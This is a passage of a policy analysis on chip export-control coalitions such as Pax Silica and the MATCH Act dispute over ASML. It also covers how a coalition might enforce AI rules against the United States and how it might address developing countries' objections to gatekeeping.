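The United States, Japan and the Netherlands achieved more as a much smaller group. The United States restricted its own exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then pressed the other two governments to do the same.

The three reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it, and each carried it out under its own law. In July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. It had kept the company's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns, out of China since 2019, but factories can also make fairly advanced chips with the better DUV machines.

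This arrangement had more depth than Pax Silica because companies needed permission for sales they could previously make freely. But it was loose, since no common body checked what each government licensed and outsiders could not compare the controls with the original understanding. In October 2023 the United States used its own rules to restrict two older ASML models that the Dutch controls had left out. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. As in COCOM, members accepted no limits on what they did at home.

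The three governments' interests have since diverged, largely because the costs fall unevenly. ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies including the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The Dutch government calls this unacceptable and says export decisions belong to each country.

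The bill would also restrict maintenance of machines already in China, where more than 300 ASML systems are operating. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or about €4.7 billion based on 2025 revenue. Critics of the bill point out that Nvidia can still sell some AI chips to China. Dutch ministers can reasonably ask why their country's largest company should give up business there while an American one gets licences.

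Withholding maintenance would probably give the suppliers more leverage than withholding new sales. Two Chinese memory companies, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of Chinese factories' chips that are usable would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Gore-Langton suggests that halting ASML's maintenance in China could also disrupt global production, as China's block on exports of chips made by Netherlands-based Nexperia did in 2025. Carmakers around the world ran short of those chips within weeks.

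The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration on a trip to Washington mainly intended to argue against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that looking like a reliable partner would help persuade Congress that existing Dutch controls were sufficient. Congress was still not persuaded in early December, when it was adding the bill to its annual defence legislation. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the measure extremely unwise, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*.

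He was speaking in Paris, before a summit that he and Macron had organised on making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Eight companies, including ASML and Airbus, used the summit to launch a coalition with plans for their own chip design centres and cloud services (IO+, *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition*, 2026). European governments had wanted more independence long before this bill, but threats of this kind strengthen the case for it. If a coalition relied on one member to discipline the rest, the others might comply for a few years while they looked for ways to manage without that member.

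### A future safety pact or a bloc against China?

American officials present Pax Silica as a defence against pressure from any supplier. According to VOA, the State Department said at the launch that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and did not mean to isolate any one country. An unnamed source told Korea JoongAng Daily that the San Francisco text does not single out China. The founding declaration does not either.

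However, the founding text criticizes "overcapacity", "unfair dumping practices" and "non-market" policies, which are standard American complaints about China. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the initiative as a way for allies to depend less on China, and Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* says the San Francisco Declaration was written "with China in mind". The two accounts overlap because China is the supplier whose pressure most of these governments fear.

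Beijing objects to the whole approach. The day after the signing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in the field. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". It argues that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone, and that excluding China would raise costs and make the members' own companies lose customers.

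China has an obvious interest in saying this, and it has used its own control over minerals to pressure other countries. It also wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the objection has merit. If Pax Silica's members later asked China to limit its training runs, they would be asking it to accept rules from a group that it could not join and that had formed largely to depend on it less. Chinese officials who already suspect that safety is an excuse for containment would have more evidence.

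Pax Silica has shown little sign of preventing wider cooperation so far. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen four days after the signing. The group could become a bigger obstacle if later talks turned to limits. Some members may also not want to join a bloc. The Atlantic Council notes that opinions on China vary within the Trump administration, and expects the administration's eventual position to affect how far allies take part.

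The Atlantic Council also suggests, more hopefully, that Pax Silica could become the vehicle for a "de facto global AI regulatory zone". Its reasons are mainly commercial. An American company that wants to sell an AI system in India or Sweden has to satisfy local rules, and common standards would make that easier. Governments could later add tests for dangerous capabilities to standards that companies already had to meet. Most of the main chip suppliers already belong to Pax Silica, so governments would not need to recruit them.

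Pax Silica could still become such a coalition despite its weak start, since the Montreal Protocol's first limits were modest too. But those limits were binding and came with trade restrictions. Pax Silica also admitted two dozen countries before a core group had agreed on anything strict, which is the opposite of the order Downs and colleagues recommend. Members that dislike regulation can now refuse to go further. The others could still act without them, as ten members did when they signed in San Francisco without waiting for the rest.

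The working group on security and resilience is probably the best place for them to start. It could agree on how data centres must protect model weights, require them to report where their chips are, and ask exporters to supply only those that comply. Members would do this to keep technology away from China, but it would also give them a chip registry and trained inspectors, both of which a safety agreement would need. Using the registry and inspectors to limit members' own AI projects would require a change of position from the US government, which has spent 2026 asking other governments to regulate less.

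## Who would hold the strongest members to the rules, and why would outsiders accept them?

A chip registry could cover American data centres as easily as Malaysian ones. But if it helped show that an American company had skipped a required safety assessment, the coalition could hardly punish the United States by refusing to sell it chips, because American companies design most advanced chips and own most of the world's AI compute. States that depend on the coalition for chips could then ask why they should obey rules they had no part in writing and that the strongest member can break.

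### Power over partners

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use global economic networks to coerce each other. These networks tend to grow unevenly, until a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state can use a hub to gather information or cut off its adversaries, but Farrell and Newman argue that it needs effective jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home to do so.

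One such hub is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained some of SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with a European Union law that the United States had pressed for.

The United States has also used this power against partners that wanted to keep an agreement. As Farrell and Newman recount, Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, and Britain, France and Germany wanted to preserve the deal. Many of their companies left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American banks. The three governments set up a special channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one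 transaction before closing in 2023.

Something similar could happen with chips. If the United States left an AI coalition, it could stop American companies from supplying the remaining members and use its rules on foreign-made products to stop TSMC as well. A member that the others cannot punish could therefore also make it harder for them to continue without it, which is the bigger problem.

### Laws and courts at home

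American chip rules have changed almost every year, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. A statute would be harder to change. Congress could write the training threshold into law, require BIS to supply all compliant countries on equal terms, and bar the president from withdrawing from the agreement unilaterally. A 2023 law set a precedent by barring the president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. But a president could challenge such a law in court, and Congress could later repeal it, even if the repeal put the country in breach of a treaty.

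Washington shows little sign of wanting to bind itself. Chatham House, in its 2026 analysis of the deadlock over AI, sees no incentive for it to do so, and Leicht takes a similar view. Trump has called the risks a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

American courts would give other governments limited help. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that an International Court of Justice judgment was not automatically enforceable in American courts. The 2018 export control law also exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a country that lost its chips unfairly would struggle to sue.

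Courts could do more against American companies. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and Congress could similarly let a rival company or a campaign group sue a developer that skipped an assessment, if the plaintiff could show that it had been harmed. This is probably the most useful protection domestic law could offer, because it would work even when the administration preferred to ignore the violation, though it would not cover secret government projects.

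### Tribunals, votes and inspectors

Other states have sometimes enforced a rule against the United States. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them in November 2003, and the EU prepared to tax $2.2 billion of American goods, including oranges from Florida, a state Bush needed to win. He lifted the tariffs within weeks, although American companies that bought steel had also lobbied for their removal.

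The same method failed twenty years later. The United States imposed new steel tariffs in 2018, citing national security. WTO panels ruled against them in December 2022, but the Biden administration rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges for years. Any American government that broke an AI agreement would probably cite national security as well.

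WTO members designed their voting rules so that no single country could block a ruling. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the one that won the case, objects. But they left the appointment of judges to ordinary consensus, so the United States could disable the system by blocking appointments. A coalition would have to protect every step from a single member's veto, for example by keeping inspectors and judges in office until their successors arrive.

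The United States might refuse to join on those terms. It holds about 16 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. It would probably want a similar veto in any body that could rule against it on AI. A compromise might give it a veto over new obligations but not over findings that a member has broken existing ones.

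Inspecting American data centres would at least help other members detect a violation. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that nuclear inspections would burden their industries while leaving American competitors alone. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear facilities to inspection too. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980, but it lets the United States choose which facilities are eligible and exclude those connected with national security.

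Congress made similar exceptions to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Under comparable exceptions for AI, inspectors could visit companies' ordinary data centres but not the sites that other governments most wanted to see. China would be unlikely to accept closer scrutiny than the United States did. Chatham House thinks China cannot currently accept any checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

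Control of the inspectors' records matters too. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, points out that the US government can use the CLOUD Act to obtain data held abroad on American-owned servers. If an American cloud company stored the coalition's registry, Washington might see the records of every member's chips, while the other members saw only what Washington chose to declare. A neutral inspectorate could reduce this risk by keeping the registry on its own computers.

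### Suppliers that could answer back

The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could penalize the United States by withholding machines, memory, chemicals or chips, though none of them would want to act alone. They have jurisdiction over important hubs, which is the first of Farrell and Newman's conditions. The main thing they lack is an arrangement for using those hubs jointly against an ally.

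They could create one in advance. If each government passed a law stopping certain exports 60 days after an independent panel found a member in serious breach, unless its parliament voted to continue them, four governments could cut off exports to the United States at the same time without any of them having to start the dispute. The EU has a roughly similar law, adopted in 2023, for responding to economic pressure from outside. It lets a weighted majority of EU governments approve a response that includes restrictions on trade and investment.

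The United States could still retaliate, and the suppliers depend on it for parts and protection. Liu hopes for a "balanced interdependence" in which countries specialise in different steps and none can dominate. Her example is a supply chain for chips that carry data by light, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies supply different components. Such a balance would discourage casual violations, but it would probably not stop an American government that believed it was about to gain a permanent lead.

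### Would allies rely on rules that one member can change?

An ally can be cautious without expecting bad faith. If there is a one in ten chance each year that Washington changes the terms, they have about a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten. A government might accept those odds for chips that become outdated in a few years, but it would be more hesitant to let its hospitals and tax offices depend on models that run in another country.

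The terms of membership in Pax Silica already seem to depend heavily on Washington. Its declarations set no entry conditions, but the State Department has said countries cannot be trusted partners in it while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the same outlet that British and German access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

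Allies could protect themselves by keeping chips on their own territory, though this would weaken the coalition's hold over them. They will probably join an arrangement that benefits them quickly, but keep looking for ways to do without it. To persuade them to stop looking, the United States would have to accept some limits it could not remove alone.

### What developing countries have said

The Straits Times reported that 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients" of standards they had not adequately helped to shape.

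Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, addressed the danger of a small group most directly. He took the calls to slow advanced AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He argued that if a few states set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back, a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He wanted decisions made under the UN, in forums open to every state.

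These governments want different things. In the speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to governments regulating AI in advance. A seat in the negotiations might satisfy Barbados but would do little to address Milei's objection.

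Experience explains some of the distrust. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, compares AI with international tax, where developing countries are pursuing a UN convention because they consider the rules made through the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, unfair. They see early involvement in AI rules as a way to avoid correcting those rules later. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, adds that standards reflect their writers' assumptions and leave everyone else with the burden of adapting.

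Some states have acted on such objections by refusing to ratify earlier Council of Europe conventions that they had not helped to draft, and pushing for a UN process instead (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, *Global AI governance*, 2024). One was the 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Russia never joined. The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in 2024. Still, about 80 states, including Ghana, Nigeria and the Philippines, have joined the European convention, so outsiders do sometimes accept rules that others wrote if they find them useful.

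Roberts and colleagues judge an institution's legitimacy partly by whether it helps states coordinate for mutual benefit and whether it makes decisions democratically. A chip coalition could benefit even a country with no large data centres, which would be safer if nobody trained a dangerous model, but the coalition would do badly on democracy if that country had no say over which models counted as dangerous.

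### The nuclear comparison

Developing countries have long made a similar complaint about nuclear supplies. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many states that buy nuclear technology argue that the suppliers' export rules restrict that right. Pakistan has applied the principle more widely, backing a Chinese-led statement on the right of all states to peaceful uses of science and technology (*Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, from its UN mission in Geneva).

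Supplier governments can reply that the treaty does not oblige anyone to sell a particular reactor, and that most buyers can get what they need by accepting inspections. But several suppliers have nuclear weapons themselves, and the suppliers' 2008 exemption for India showed they would relax their conditions for a country they wanted as a partner.

The complaint is stronger for AI in some ways. Most buyers of nuclear technology had promised by treaty not to acquire weapons, in return for promises of access and eventual disarmament. States have made no such bargain over chips, which also have far more civilian uses.

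A coalition that kept to its stated purpose would restrict outsiders much less than the complaint about gatekeeping implies. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on training runs would not affect a health ministry that wants 200 chips to run finished models. The ministry has more reason to worry that exporters will refuse to supply the chips because its country is in a border dispute or is friendly with China. Founders could answer part of the complaint by limiting their own companies first, since a rule that falls mainly on its authors is hard to call gatekeeping. For the same reason, a coalition that could not restrain the United States would have trouble persuading other states to accept its rules.

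### What would make the rules easier to accept?

A coalition could give outsiders more than an invitation to comply, but each concession would cost its members something.

| Concession | Cost in speed | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria | Members must agree on them first, though later admissions should be quicker | They could not refuse a qualified rival or admit an unqualified friend |
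| A seat in rule-making | Weeks or months of consultation on each rule | Small if the seat has no vote, large if it has a veto |
| Guaranteed access to compute | Little, once the capacity exists | Members could not use the supply as leverage in unrelated disputes |
| Appeals | None if penalties apply in the meantime, months if they do not | An outside panel could overturn a penalty |
| UN endorsement | Months or years | Other governments could demand weaker terms |
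| Scientific review | Months, unless the reviewers have a deadline | Reviewers could conclude that a threshold is wrong |

The easiest first step would be to publish criteria for joining. These could require a national law on large training runs, a working regulator and regular inspections, regardless of a country's alliances. A government could then decide whether joining was worthwhile before spending money on new laws.

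Non-members would gain little from having representatives whom the coalition could ignore. At a Geneva summit in July, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock how the UN could offer developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table", according to Stokel-Walker. The coalition could give representatives elected by non-members the right to propose changes and to receive a written answer within, say, 60 days. Giving each representative a veto would recreate the consensus problem the coalition was meant to escape.

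Most of these governments probably want access above all. Chatham House finds that many put it ahead of regulation. At the Bridgetown summit in November, participants proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Third World Network reports that civil society groups have also asked for a public computing facility for researchers in developing countries.

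One per cent of the world's AI compute would be a fairly generous pool. By Stanford HAI's figures, that is about 171,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly what the world adds in three days at the current rate of growth. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $5 billion, before buildings and electricity, which is more than the $3 billion Guterres initially hopes to raise for AI capacity in general. If the chips were all in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under two days, so the pools would need inspectors too, though a few shared sites would be easier to watch than thousands of separate ones.

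A guarantee of access must also have limits, or members would lose their main penalty. The coalition could promise to cut off a country only after finding that it had broken the AI rules, and let it appeal. The UN added a similar safeguard to its sanctions on people linked to al-Qaida after European judges objected that those listed had no fair way to challenge the decision. An independent ombudsperson now reviews requests to be taken off the list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, they are removed unless every member of the sanctions committee disagrees or the Security Council takes up the case. A chip coalition could apply its penalty at once and put the same burden on members that wanted to keep it after a successful appeal.

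UN endorsement can turn a small group's rules into something close to a general standard. In 2005 the Security Council strongly urged all states to implement FATF's recommendations. China or Russia could veto a similar resolution on AI. The General Assembly has no veto, but a majority there might ask for more chips and fewer restrictions in return.

Scientific review would be easier to obtain. The UN's AI panel could examine whether a threshold matched the evidence about dangerous models without approving the coalition. Roberts and colleagues note that other countries gave Britain's AI Safety Institute a lukewarm reception, partly because Britain had set it up alone. If the coalition relied only on its own experts, other countries might turn to a different group. In September, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that the BRICS countries, which include China and India, set up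 their own mechanism for evaluating AI scientifically, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*.

### Dividing the work, or dividing the world

Defenders of the UN and advocates of small coalitions could agree on a division of labour. The UN would assess the evidence, agree on common terms, collect incident reports and help poorer states build expertise. A coalition would control chips, inspect large data centres and respond to violations. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) likewise recommends developing solutions in smaller settings and using large gatherings to spread them.

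The July dialogue in Geneva produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House suggests that it could start with technical matters such as shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. These would let a developer in Kenya show that it met several countries' rules without paying for separate certificates. Chatham House accepts that the arrangement could not bind the United States or China.

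Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen the loose network of existing institutions than create a powerful new one. They point to climate policy, where governments stopped relying on a single central agreement after Copenhagen and encouraged action by cities, companies and smaller groups. They doubt that an agency modelled on the IAEA is viable, partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. ASML's monopoly is a good reason to doubt that AI lacks such bottlenecks for the largest models, but they are right about biased hiring software and most other uses, which need few chips. Their evidence also shows that a small membership is not enough, since the Global Partnership on AI began with 15 members in 2020 and made little progress towards meaningful rules.

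Snower and Twomey (2026), in *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, go further and recommend coalitions that enforce their rules through trade and, if necessary, sanctions. They call this a second-best solution when global coordination is not feasible.

The main objection is that coalitions would turn into rival blocs. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), whose 29 founding members include Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia. Chinese grants and loans have supported projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData figures cited by Business Standard. A country that disliked the American coalition's terms could turn to China for money and freely available models, though China cannot yet supply many advanced chips. *Rise of new form of ‘digital colonialism’ in AI era*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run Global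 Times, argues that exclusive blocs encourage other countries to develop substitutes. That argument serves Beijing's interests, but Falkner makes a similar point about outsiders resisting climate clubs.

For now, many countries are dealing with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is considering joining WAICO. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese model while Saudi Arabia expands its computing with Nvidia chips. Belonging to both groups is practical as long as one deals with supply chains and the other with standards. Dual membership would also be compatible with safety rules, because a country could submit its training runs to inspection and still buy Chinese software.

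The State Department's warning makes this harder, since the department treats involvement in a rival initiative as a reason for distrust, whatever a country does with its chips. Washington could drop that condition and ask only for safeguards against resale. But it built its export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and a country that works closely with Beijing will struggle to convince American officials that safeguards are enough.
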